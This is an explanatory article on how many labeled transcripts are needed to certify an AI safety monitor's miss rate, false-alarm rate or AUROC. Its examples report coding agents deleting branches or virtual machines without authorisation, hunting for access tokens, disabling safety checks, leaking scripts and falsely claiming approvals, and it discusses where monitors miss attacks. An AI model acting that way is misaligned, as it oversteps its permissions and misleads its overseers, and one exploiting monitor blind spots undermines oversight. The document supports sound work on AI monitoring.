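# How much labeled data is needed to certify a safety monitor's reliability

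## What a safety monitor is and what it means to certify one

A safety monitor is a system that reads what an AI model (the monitored model) does and scores how suspicious it looks. Depending on the design, it reads the model's inputs, outputs, actions, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). A high enough score raises a flag, and a person or a second program then decides whether to block the action, stop the run or investigate.

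Suppose a company gives programming work to coding agents, AI models that edit files and run commands on their own. Most of what they do is routine, but occasionally an agent does something nobody authorised. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a paper from the University of Southern California, lists several cases, including a model that ran a destructive cleanup on virtual machines the user had not named, and agents that merged code changes without authorisation and falsely claimed approvals. The company therefore uses another language model as a monitor, which reads the record of every run and flags those that contain an unauthorised action. Before relying on the flags, the company wants to know how often the monitor fails, so it must collect runs, have someone judge which ones are bad, and compare those judgements with the flags. The number of runs it needs depends on what it wants to claim about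 the monitor.

AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors like this one during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, which makes oversight of agents in use more important. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. But best practices, validated methods and even common terms for checking deployed AI systems are still at an early stage, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues,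 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST.

### Two kinds of monitor

The company's monitor closely resembles a real one, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail. Claude Code is a coding agent that by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. A fast first stage either approves an action or flags it, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. Auto mode has since become the default on several subscription plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains.

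The other main kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on the monitored model's internal activations. A probe needs access to those activations, whereas a language-model monitor needs only text. But a probe takes far less compute to run, and it doesn't rely on what the agent writes. A developer can combine the two. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer above them, and then two more layers of automated investigation before people respond.

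GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which monitors review transcripts after the fact, and human reviewers judge what the monitors flag and decide on a response. A flag is useful only if it leads to further action, but a claim about the monitor's error rates covers the flagging step alone. If a later filter discards a correct flag, the harmful run still goes unseen even though the monitor flagged it.

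### Scores, thresholds and errors

A transcript is one unit that the monitor scores. It can be a conversation, an agent's whole run, or sometimes a single action. A positive is a transcript that contains the behaviour the monitor should catch, here an unauthorised action, and a negative is one that does not. A label records whether a transcript was judged positive or negative, and a test treats it as the truth. The ten transcripts below are fictional, though the positives are based on incidents that Anthropic describes.

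| Transcript | What the agent did | Label | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted remote branches after a vague request to tidy up | Positive | 96 |
| 2 | Hunted for other access tokens after a login error | Positive | 88 |
| 3 | Ran a database migration that the user had ordered | Negative | 81 |
| 4 | Retried a failed deployment with the safety check off | Positive | 74 |
| 5 | Deleted temporary files that it had created itself | Negative | 60 |
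| 6 | Installed a package that the project already listed | Negative | 52 |
| 7 | Posted a private script to an outside website | Positive | 52 |
| 8 | Rewrote a test at the user's request | Negative | 30 |
| 9 | Reformatted source files | Negative | 17 |
| 10 | Read the documentation | Negative | 5 |

The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a transcript. At a threshold of 70, the monitor flags transcripts 1 to 4. It catches three of the four positives and misses transcript 7, so its miss rate (the share of positives it does not flag) is 1/4, or 25%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 75%. The monitor also wrongly flags transcript 3, one of the six negatives, so its false-alarm rate (the share of negatives it flags) is 1/6, or about 17%.

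Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At a threshold of 85, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses half the positives. At 50, it catches all four positives but also flags half the negatives. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

The area under that curve, the AUROC, measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. Transcripts 1 and 2 each outscore all six negatives, transcript 4 outscores five, and transcript 7 outscores three and ties with one. The total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 3.5 = 20.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.854. Perfect separation would give 1, and random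 scores would give about 0.5.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a low miss rate at the threshold a company uses, because AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, while a strict threshold uses only the far left of it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language-model monitors on agents that had received a hidden harmful task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. With each detector's threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, on the agent where the gap was widest.

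### Confidence and power

A monitor can perform better on a test sample than it would in general. Suppose the company tests on 20 positives and the monitor flags every one, for an observed miss rate of zero. A monitor that really misses 14% of positives would still catch all 20 in about one test in twenty (0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.049). So the company can rule out miss rates above roughly 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. That 14% is an upper confidence bound, and it is one-sided because the company only worries about the monitor being worse than it looks. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular bound. If many testers computed bounds this way, the true miss rate would lie above the bound in at most 5% of the tests.

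Power is the probability that a monitor that meets the standard passes the test. With the same 20 positives and the rule that a single miss means failure, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5%, well below the 14% limit, passes with probability 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. The company would therefore reject this monitor nearly two times in three, even though it meets the standard. With more labels, the test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim, which raises the power.

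*Truthgate* (2026) describes a checker that compares coding agents' behaviour with a log the agents cannot edit. Its pilot had a false-alarm limit of 3% and failed with 2 false alarms among 57 negatives, or 3.5%. One of the two came from a rule that mistook a Python variable called "nc" for the networking tool netcat. Without that mistake, the rate would have been 1.8% and the pilot would have passed. But a pass would have been weak evidence of reliability. A checker with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 3% would pass such a test about half the time, and one with a rate of 6%, twice the limit, would pass about one time in seven. In the main study, one version of the checker caught 27 of 55 cheating runs, or 49%, with an interval from 36% to 62%, so even 55 positives leave a wide range of possible rates.

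### From "reliable" to a claim that a test can support

The claim "the monitor is reliable" is too vague to test. monika_j and Hobbhahn begin to make it testable by splitting it into separate claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred, and that the monitors are themselves trustworthy. The detection claim is the one that labeled transcripts can help test, but it doesn't specify a detection rate, so "would detect" could mean half the time or 999 times in 1,000.

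To certify a monitor is to show, at a stated confidence, that a named error rate or score meets a stated limit for a stated population. A complete certificate has five parts:

1. The error rate or score: miss rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC. The first two also need a fixed threshold, because moving the threshold changes both.
2. The limit that it must meet.
3. The confidence, 95% in the examples here.
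4. The population of transcripts, including how they arose and what counts as one transcript.
5. The monitored models it covers: only those in the test, or future ones too.

The population is the easiest part to leave vague, and it can change the answer more than anything else on the list. In AISI's tests for *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Whether the unit is a single action or a whole run also matters. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for single actions. If errors were independent, a run with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

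On the fifth part, a test on today's agents supports a claim only about today's agents. Extending that claim to next year's agents requires evidence on how much results vary between models, and they can vary a good deal. Every probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Developers train a probe on one model's activations, so a certificate for future models would cover the method for making probes rather than any one probe.

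Three claims about the company's monitor show how different the demands can be, all at 95% confidence:

- The miss rate is below 1%. Of all runs with an unauthorised action, the monitor lets fewer than one in a hundred through. Only positives count towards this claim.
- The false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If the agents complete 10,000 harmless runs a day, reviewers see fewer than ten needless flags a day on average. Only negatives count here.
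- The average AUROC across the monitored models is known to within 0.02. The 95% interval reaches no more than 0.02 to either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.95 would come with a range no wider than 0.93 to 0.97.

The AUROC claim sets a maximum margin of error but no minimum score, so a poor monitor could satisfy it. The margin is also fairly wide, at twice the gap between the probe and the text monitor that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared.

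A monitor's false-alarm rate is measured on harmless transcripts and its miss rate on harmful ones, so the number of labels needed must be worked out separately for each. Harmless examples are plentiful in ordinary traffic, but harmful ones are scarce. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but had only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The full monitor missed 17% of those 52 cases.

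### Training, threshold-setting and testing

Developers use some labels to train a monitor, others to set its threshold, and the rest to test the finished monitor. Training applies to language-model monitors as well as probes, since rewording a monitor's instructions after studying its mistakes fits it to those transcripts. Only the test labels can support a certificate, so developers need additional labels for training and setting the threshold.

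The table of ten transcripts shows why the company needs separate sets to choose its threshold and to measure its miss rate. Having seen the scores, it could set the threshold just under 52, the lowest score of the four positives, and report a miss rate of zero. The rate would be zero only because the company chose the threshold to fit these scores. A fifth positive from the same source is as likely as any of the other four to have the lowest score of the five, so (ignoring ties) it has a 1/5 chance of falling below the threshold. The expected miss rate on new transcripts is therefore 20%.

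Repeated revision causes the same problem more gradually. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a monitor's instructions, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on 50 positives. If their errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one version will show a miss rate of 4% or less. A developer who picks that version and reports its result will understate the true miss rate because of chance.

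Both habits appear in published work. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its monitor on the same 52 real cases from which it reports miss rates, and used them to decide what the monitor should read. Its 17% miss rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for new cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the negative steps in the test itself. This is fair for comparing detectors, since all of them are treated the same way. But it sets the false-alarm rate to 1% on the test data, so the test can't independently check whether that rate holds on new runs.

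*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) describes a more careful routine, although the work comes from a company that sells approval tools. Beno had 2,643 synthetic agent actions labeled blind against 28 rules and kept part of the data sealed. After the initial studies, he wrote 16 new scenarios and tested the models again on those. A certificate requires new test data like this. Once a developer changes the monitor in response to the results, those transcripts have become training data, and the next certificate requires new ones.

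## Bounding the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold

Suppose the company has finished its monitor, fixed the threshold and set aside fresh transcripts for the test. It wants to certify a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. At a fixed threshold the monitor either flags a positive or misses it, so the result depends only on how many positives the company tests and how many the monitor misses.

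### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test passes the monitor only if it catches every positive. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% catches all of n random positives with probability 0.99^n, and a worse monitor is less likely to catch them all. The company needs at least 299 positives to bring 0.99^n down to 0.05, so that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more passes at most 5% of the time.

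For any limit p and confidence 1−δ, the condition is (1−p)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p), rounded up to a whole number.

| Limit on the miss rate | Positives needed at 95% confidence, all caught | Rule of three (3/p) | Positives needed at 90% confidence, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 45 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 2,302 |

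The "rule of three" approximates the number of positives, n, that a monitor must catch without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p. For small p, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1−p) is close to −p. Equivalently, after n positives without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

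The same formula bounds the false-alarm rate, with negatives in place of positives. To certify a rate below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 negatives with no false alarms. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same number for an AI-text detector that should not flag human authors.

Even so, 2,995 negatives may be easier to find than 299 positives. Anthropic's monitor had only 52 real positives, and catching all of them would have supported an upper limit of 5.6% on its miss rate.

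Kaur applies the rule to eight public test suites for AI models, most of which contain prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Seven are large enough to certify a harm rate below 1%, but none is large enough to certify one below 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known suite.

### What the rule assumes

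Above all, the positives must be independent random draws from the population the claim covers. If the claim covers unauthorised actions in the company's real work, the company must sample from those actions. If it tests on 299 staged actions instead, it can certify the monitor only for actions staged in the same way. Kaur shows that a clean result on one population puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike, because the failures could all lie in cases that the test almost never draws. AISI's miss rates for a single monitor varied widely, which shows that the concern is practical.

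The bound holds even if some positives are harder to catch than others, because a random sample mixes easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. It applies to the average miss rate over that mix, so a low bound doesn't rule out complete failure on a rare type. If credential theft accounts for 0.5% of all unauthorised actions, a monitor could miss every theft and still have a miss rate below 1%.

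Independence means that knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. Runs that share a task or a codebase are often not independent, in which case 299 of them provide less information than the formula assumes.

The rule also assumes that the labels are correct, that nobody adjusts the monitor or threshold in response to the test, and that the company chooses the number of positives before it sees any results.

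Even when all this holds, 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, and *Two Conformal Constructions* makes the same point about its own bound. Suppose a company tests only monitors with a miss rate of 2%. About one in 400 would pass the 299-positive test, and all of those passes would be mistakes. The 5% limits how often bad monitors pass, but the share of passing monitors that are bad also depends on which monitors the company tests.

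### When the monitor misses some positives

One miss fails the zero-failure test, but the company can still calculate a bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of exactly 5%. With one miss among n positives, "this good or better" means no misses or one, so the bound p solves

(1−p)^n + n × p × (1−p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

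One miss among 299 positives gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the miss rate. To bring the bound back below 1%, the company needs 473 positives if the monitor misses one, or 628 if it misses two. It must choose the number of positives and the number of misses allowed before testing, since adding positives after a disappointing result raises the chance of passing a bad monitor.

The more familiar method takes the observed rate and adds a multiple of its standard error. With no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so this method would put the upper bound at zero even with only five positives. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the method because, near 0% and 100%, its intervals contain the true rate much less often than they should. The paper instead uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify control programs for simulated robots and vehicles, testing them without access to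 the programs' internals.

Tables from GS and colleagues show that certification takes more trials as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. To certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100. In the last case the observed rate is 4.4%, only 0.6 percentage points below the limit. One program failed in 4.6% of 10,000 simulated runs but was not certified, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. GS and colleagues had raised the confidence level to cover nine noise settings at once. For a single setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the program would have passed.

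Anthropic's monitor missed nine of its 52 cases, which gives an upper bound of 28% on the miss rate. This bound is probably too low because the tuning used the same cases.

### Power, and how many misses to allow

Under the zero-failure rule, the company is unlikely to accept a bad monitor but will often reject a good one. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, catches all 299 positives with probability 0.995^299, or 22%. Even a monitor with a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, passes only 74% of the time.

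Allowing some misses raises the power, at the price of more positives. Each plan below certifies a miss rate under 1% at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Positives needed | Power if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Power if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

To choose a plan, the company first picks a true miss rate that should pass and decides how often it should pass. Suppose it wants a monitor with a 0.5% miss rate to pass at least 80% of the time. For each allowed number of misses, starting at zero, it finds the smallest number of positives for which a monitor at the 1% limit passes no more than 5% of the time. It then calculates how often a monitor at 0.5% would pass under that plan. The first plan to reach 80% has 1,941 positives and allows up to 12 misses.

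That is more than six times the 299 positives required by the zero-failure rule, because a miss rate of 0.5% is hard to distinguish from one of 1%. If the company expects its monitor to miss only 0.1%, 473 positives are enough. It could instead certify only that the miss rate is below 2%, which takes 386 positives with at most three misses. A monitor with a 0.5% miss rate passes that test 87% of the time.

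For the false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the same procedure requires about 19,400 negatives and allows up to 12 false alarms, if a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% should pass at least 80% of the time. At 10,000 harmless runs a day, two days would supply enough transcripts, though they may not be representative of a year.

A test suite large enough to put a useful bound on one monitor's failure rate can still be too small to show that it beats another monitor. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 cases per system to have 80% power to detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

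### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

AI developers face the same problem when they report that a model can't do something dangerous. Each trial is an attempt at the task, and a success counts against the developer's claim, just as a miss counts against the claim that a monitor is reliable. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such a report as a claim that the success rate is below a stated threshold, and derive exact tests and power curves for it. They apply these to published evaluations and find that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

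Trials are also easy to miscount here. Kaur gives the example of an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the one before. Those prompts form one trial, because they are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed population. A second trial requires someone to start again with no knowledge of the first. Kaur also recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If the procedure rarely succeeds on that model, its failure on another is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

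### Testing in stages

Positives are scarce and arrive slowly, so the company may want to check the results as it goes. Suppose it declares success at 299 positives if there are no misses. Otherwise it continues to 473 and allows one miss in total, then, if that fails, to 628 and allows two. Each test has an error rate of 5% when used alone, but using them in sequence gives a bad monitor three chances to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% passes at the first check with probability 4.95%, at the second with 2.60% and at the third with 1.79%, for a total of 9.3%.

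More frequent checks make this much worse. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) study whether updating a language model changes its decisions outside the area the developer declared. Each decision either changes or doesn't, so the mathematics is the same as for misses. In their simulation with a 2% limit, they recalculated the Clopper–Pearson bound after every five samples, up to 20,000. This wrongly certified 33% of the updates whose true rate was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. GS and colleagues suggest adding trials only while a certificate still looks possible. That would save work, but the numbers in their table hold only for a sample size chosen in advance.

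A sequential test allows a check after every label without this inflation. One version uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are at a miss rate of 0.5% with how probable they are at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each catch multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each miss multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. If the true miss rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

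0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.005/0.01) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

The ratio therefore does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. At higher miss rates the chance is smaller. The company can check the ratio as often as it likes and certify the monitor as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 595 positives if the monitor misses none, and each miss adds about 138.

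The company can also add a lower boundary, at which it stops the test and fails the monitor. *agent-risk* (2026) uses such a boundary for the rate at which AI agents cause harm, applying the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. If the company stops when the ratio falls to 0.2, a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% wrongly fails at most 20% of the time. Three misses among the first 90 positives would end the test, so the company wouldn't use hundreds of scarce positives on a monitor that is doing badly.

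Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a test of Wald's type needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Usama and Qadir give a formula for the smallest average number of positives any such method could need. For the company's 1% limit, a monitor that misses 0.5% and 80% power, that minimum is about 1,230, compared with 1,941 for the fixed plan. Individual tests can run much longer than the average, so the company can't know in advance how much labelling it will need.

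A confidence sequence is more flexible. It gives an upper bound after every label, and with 95% probability all of these bounds hold at once. The company could then watch the bound fall and decide later which limit to claim. Usama and Qadir compare the costs for a 2% limit when no failures occur:

| Method | Samples needed with no failures | Wrongly certified when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
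| Zero-failure test with a fixed sample | 149 | 4.9% |
| Sequential test for a limit set in advance | 172 | 3.3% |
| Confidence sequence | 451 | 0.05% |

The first error rate follows from the formula, and the other two come from simulation. A company that will never have more than 150 positives should use the fixed test, because neither of the other methods could certify anything with so few. If positives keep arriving and the limit is already settled, the sequential test needs only slightly more data and lets the company check constantly.

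### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

All these tests assume a fixed threshold. If the company instead wants to find a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, it can choose one using labeled data and still have a valid guarantee, as long as the calculation accounts for that choice.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a method based on ranked scores. In its simplest form, the company scores 59 independent negatives and sets the threshold at the highest score. Exactly 5% of all negatives exceed some particular score, and the threshold can fall below that score only if none of the 59 exceeds it. The probability of that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so with at least 95% confidence, the monitor will flag no more than 5% of new negatives. The calculation and sample size are the same as in the zero-failure rule. With 93 negatives the company can use the second-highest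 score, and with 124 the third-highest, which lowers the threshold and lets the monitor catch more positives.

With too few negatives, no threshold qualifies. One of Gao's experiments had 23 independent negatives for setting the threshold of a probe on a web agent. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Without this requirement, the experiment would have reported a false-alarm rate of zero for a monitor that never raised an alarm.

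Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, apply a similar method to a program that uses video of gallbladder operations to confirm whether the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to proceed safely. A false confirmation could contribute to an injury. They start from the strictest threshold and relax it step by step. At each step they calculate the probability of getting as few false confirmations as they observed if the true rate were at the acceptable limit, and they stop before that probability exceeds 10%. Trying many thresholds does not inflate the error, because relaxing the threshold can only raise the false-confirmation rate. The procedure would have to wrongly pass a test at the edge of the acceptable range before it could reach an unacceptable threshold, and that happens at most 10% of the time. At this 90% confidence, the smallest usable samples are 22 cases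 for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%.

The same method can bound the miss rate, with the threshold set just below the score of the lowest-scoring positive. In the fictional table of ten transcripts, that threshold caught all four positives, but four are only enough to certify that the miss rate is below 53%. Certifying a miss rate below 1% would again take 299 positives.

Some calibration methods offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average, over many possible calibration samples, with one that keeps it below the limit with high probability. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs 19 negatives instead of 59. But a company that sets its threshold at the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance of exceeding that limit. The average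 stays within the limit only because other samples would give much lower rates, and a company that calibrates once doesn't benefit from those other samples.

The surgical study shows how either kind of guarantee can fail for a subgroup. Three experts disagreed about 39 of the test videos, with one judging each video adequate and the other two not. Standard calibration, which limited wrong confirmations to 10% on average, wrongly confirmed 8 of these disputed videos, or 21%. When Xiang and colleagues applied the limit to disputed videos as a separate group, the program wrongly confirmed only 2 of the 39, but the share of adequate videos that it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. Each group that gets its own limit also needs its own minimum sample.

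Many language-model monitors return only "allow" or "block", with no score to calibrate. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) vary the monitor's instructions instead. They write candidate instructions using training data, then use separate attacks to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each candidate's miss rate. A candidate passes if its bound is within the permitted limit, and they choose the passing candidate that blocks the least harmless traffic. Since each candidate is another chance to pass by luck, they divide the permitted error among them. With ten candidates and a total error of 5%, each must pass at 99.5% confidence. If the limit is 1% and the monitor misses no attacks, this raises the number of attacks needed from 299 to 528, and the same 528 can be used to test all ten candidates.

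None of these guarantees holds if the population changes. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents meet planted malicious instructions, thresholds intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything. One of the AgentDojo probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 positive cases. A company that sets its threshold using only negatives still needs to test the miss rate at that threshold, and it can use all its positives to do so.

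## Sample size for the AUROC

A company that hasn't chosen a threshold yet, or that first wants to know which of two monitors is better, can estimate the AUROC instead of the two error rates. The binomial bounds don't apply to the AUROC, because it is an average over pairs of transcripts and every transcript appears in many pairs.

### Why a million pairs are not a million observations

In the fictional table of ten transcripts, the AUROC came to 20.5 of 24 pairs. Statisticians call this share the Mann–Whitney (or Wilcoxon) statistic and use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. With m positives and n negatives,

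AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (m × n).

Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005) prove in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* that this share equals the true AUROC on average, whatever the numbers of positives and negatives. The mix affects only the precision of the estimate, so a company can test on equal numbers of each even if unauthorised actions are very rare in its real traffic.

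A test with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives has a million pairs, but they aren't independent because they come from only 2,000 transcripts. One positive with an unusually low score can fall below many negatives, which produces many badly ranked pairs at once. At an AUROC of 0.95, a million independent pairs would give a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) of 0.0002. The actual standard error is about 0.005, or 23 times as large. A sample of 1,900 independent pairs would give the same error.

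A radiology example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) analysed one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, of which 51 were abnormal. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gave 2,958 pairs, and the AUROC was 0.893. The standard error was 0.032; it would have been 0.006 if the pairs had been independent. Reusing images still reduced the number needed, because similar precision would have taken about 100 pairs, or 200 images, if each image had appeared in only one pair.

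### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil's formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, accounts for the shared transcripts:

variance = [θ(1−θ) + (m−1)(Q₁−θ²) + (n−1)(Q₂−θ²)] / (m × n)

- θ is the true AUROC.
- m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives.
- Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative.
- Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives.

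If the pairs were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would equal θ² and only the first term would remain. The second term measures how much pairs that share a negative tend to succeed or fail together, and the third does the same for pairs that share a positive.

Q₁ and Q₂ are unknown before a test, so Hanley and McNeil suggest calculating them from θ alone, as Q₁ = θ/(2−θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1+θ). These expressions are exact if both groups' scores follow exponential distributions, which have a long tail of high values.

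For an AUROC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and θ² is 0.9025. With 100 positives and 100 negatives,

variance = (0.0475 + 99 × 0.00226 + 99 × 0.02314) / 10,000 = 0.000256,

so the standard error is 0.016. With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives, it is 0.0215. The second test uses 25 times as many labels and is less precise, because it has half as many positives.

With 50 positives and only 50 negatives, the standard error would have been 0.0227, so the other 4,950 negatives hardly reduced it. By this formula, adding seven positives instead would have reduced it slightly more.

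### From a wanted interval to a number of labels

To find a sample size, the company starts with the margin of error it wants and works backwards. A 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a margin of 0.02 requires a standard error of 0.0102. If the company labels R negatives for every positive, it needs approximately

m = [(Q₂−θ²) + (Q₁−θ²)/R] / (standard error)²

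positives. For an AUROC of 0.95 and equal numbers, this is 0.0254/0.0102², or 244. The exact answer is 245 positives and 245 negatives, which the company can get by solving the full formula as a quadratic equation, as the online calculator *Calculate the sample size necessary to estimate an AUROC* does.

| Expected AUROC | Positives for a margin of 0.02, with as many negatives | Positives for a margin of 0.02, with unlimited negatives | Positives for a margin of 0.01, with as many negatives |
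|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 940 | 683 | 3,757 |
| 0.90 | 489 | 410 | 1,953 |
| 0.95 | 245 | 223 | 977 |
| 0.98 | 98 | 94 | 389 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A better monitor needs fewer labels for the same margin, so a company that expects an AUROC of 0.95 and gets 0.90 will have a wider interval than it planned. These numbers are for one monitor on one monitored model, and they account only for random variation in which transcripts the company drew.

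To certify a minimum AUROC instead of a margin, the company needs the lower end of its interval to be above that minimum. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (Shu and Zou, 2022) gives a formula for the sample size that achieves this with a chosen probability, called assurance, which plays the role of power. Shu and Zou point out that planning for an average interval width gives an assurance of only 50%.

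Suppose the monitor's true AUROC is 0.95 and the company wants to show that it is above 0.90. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, Shu and Zou's formula gives 57 positives and 57 negatives for an assurance of 50%, or 117 of each for 80%.

### When the scores have a different shape

The number of labels needed depends on how the scores are distributed, which the company doesn't know in advance. Cortes and Mohri object in *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC Curve* that Hanley and McNeil's assumption that scores are exponentially distributed may not hold in many cases, so the narrow intervals based on it may be unsafe.

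The assumption also affects how much extra negatives help. At an AUROC of 0.95, it implies that the positives' scores are far more spread out than the negatives', so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the positives. If both groups instead follow bell curves of equal width, extra negatives help more, but 50 positives with 5,000 negatives still give the same standard error as 100 of each, 0.014.

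Obuchowski, a statistician at the Cleveland Clinic, proposed a variance formula that starts from bell curves and is more cautious. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses it to plan studies with several readers:

variance = 0.0099 × e^(−a²/2) × [(5a² + 8) + (a² + 8)/R] / m

Here a is √2 times the z-score below which a share θ of a normal distribution lies. For an AUROC of 0.95, the z-score is 1.645, so a is 2.33. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the variance is 0.0321/m. A margin of 0.02 requires a standard error of 0.0102, which takes 0.0321/0.0102², or 308, positives.

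This caution can make the required sample larger than necessary. In an imaging study with 45 abnormal and 69 normal cases, Obuchowski's formula gave a variance 36% higher than the estimate from the data. Shu and Zou simulated tests designed to show, with 80% assurance, that an AUROC of 0.90 is above 0.85. The tests succeeded 97% of the time with the 650 cases required by Obuchowski's formula, and 83% of the time with the 412 required by Shu and Zou's.

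Without assuming anything about the scores, a company can use an upper limit on the variance of the AUROC estimate. Cortes and Mohri cite a maximum of θ(1−θ)/N, where θ is the AUROC and N is the size of the smaller class. The variance reaches this maximum when, for instance, 95% of positives score above every negative and the other 5% score below every negative. The AUROC is then the share of positives in the first group, so estimating it is like estimating recall. A monitor that works well on most unauthorised actions but misses one kind would come close to this pattern.

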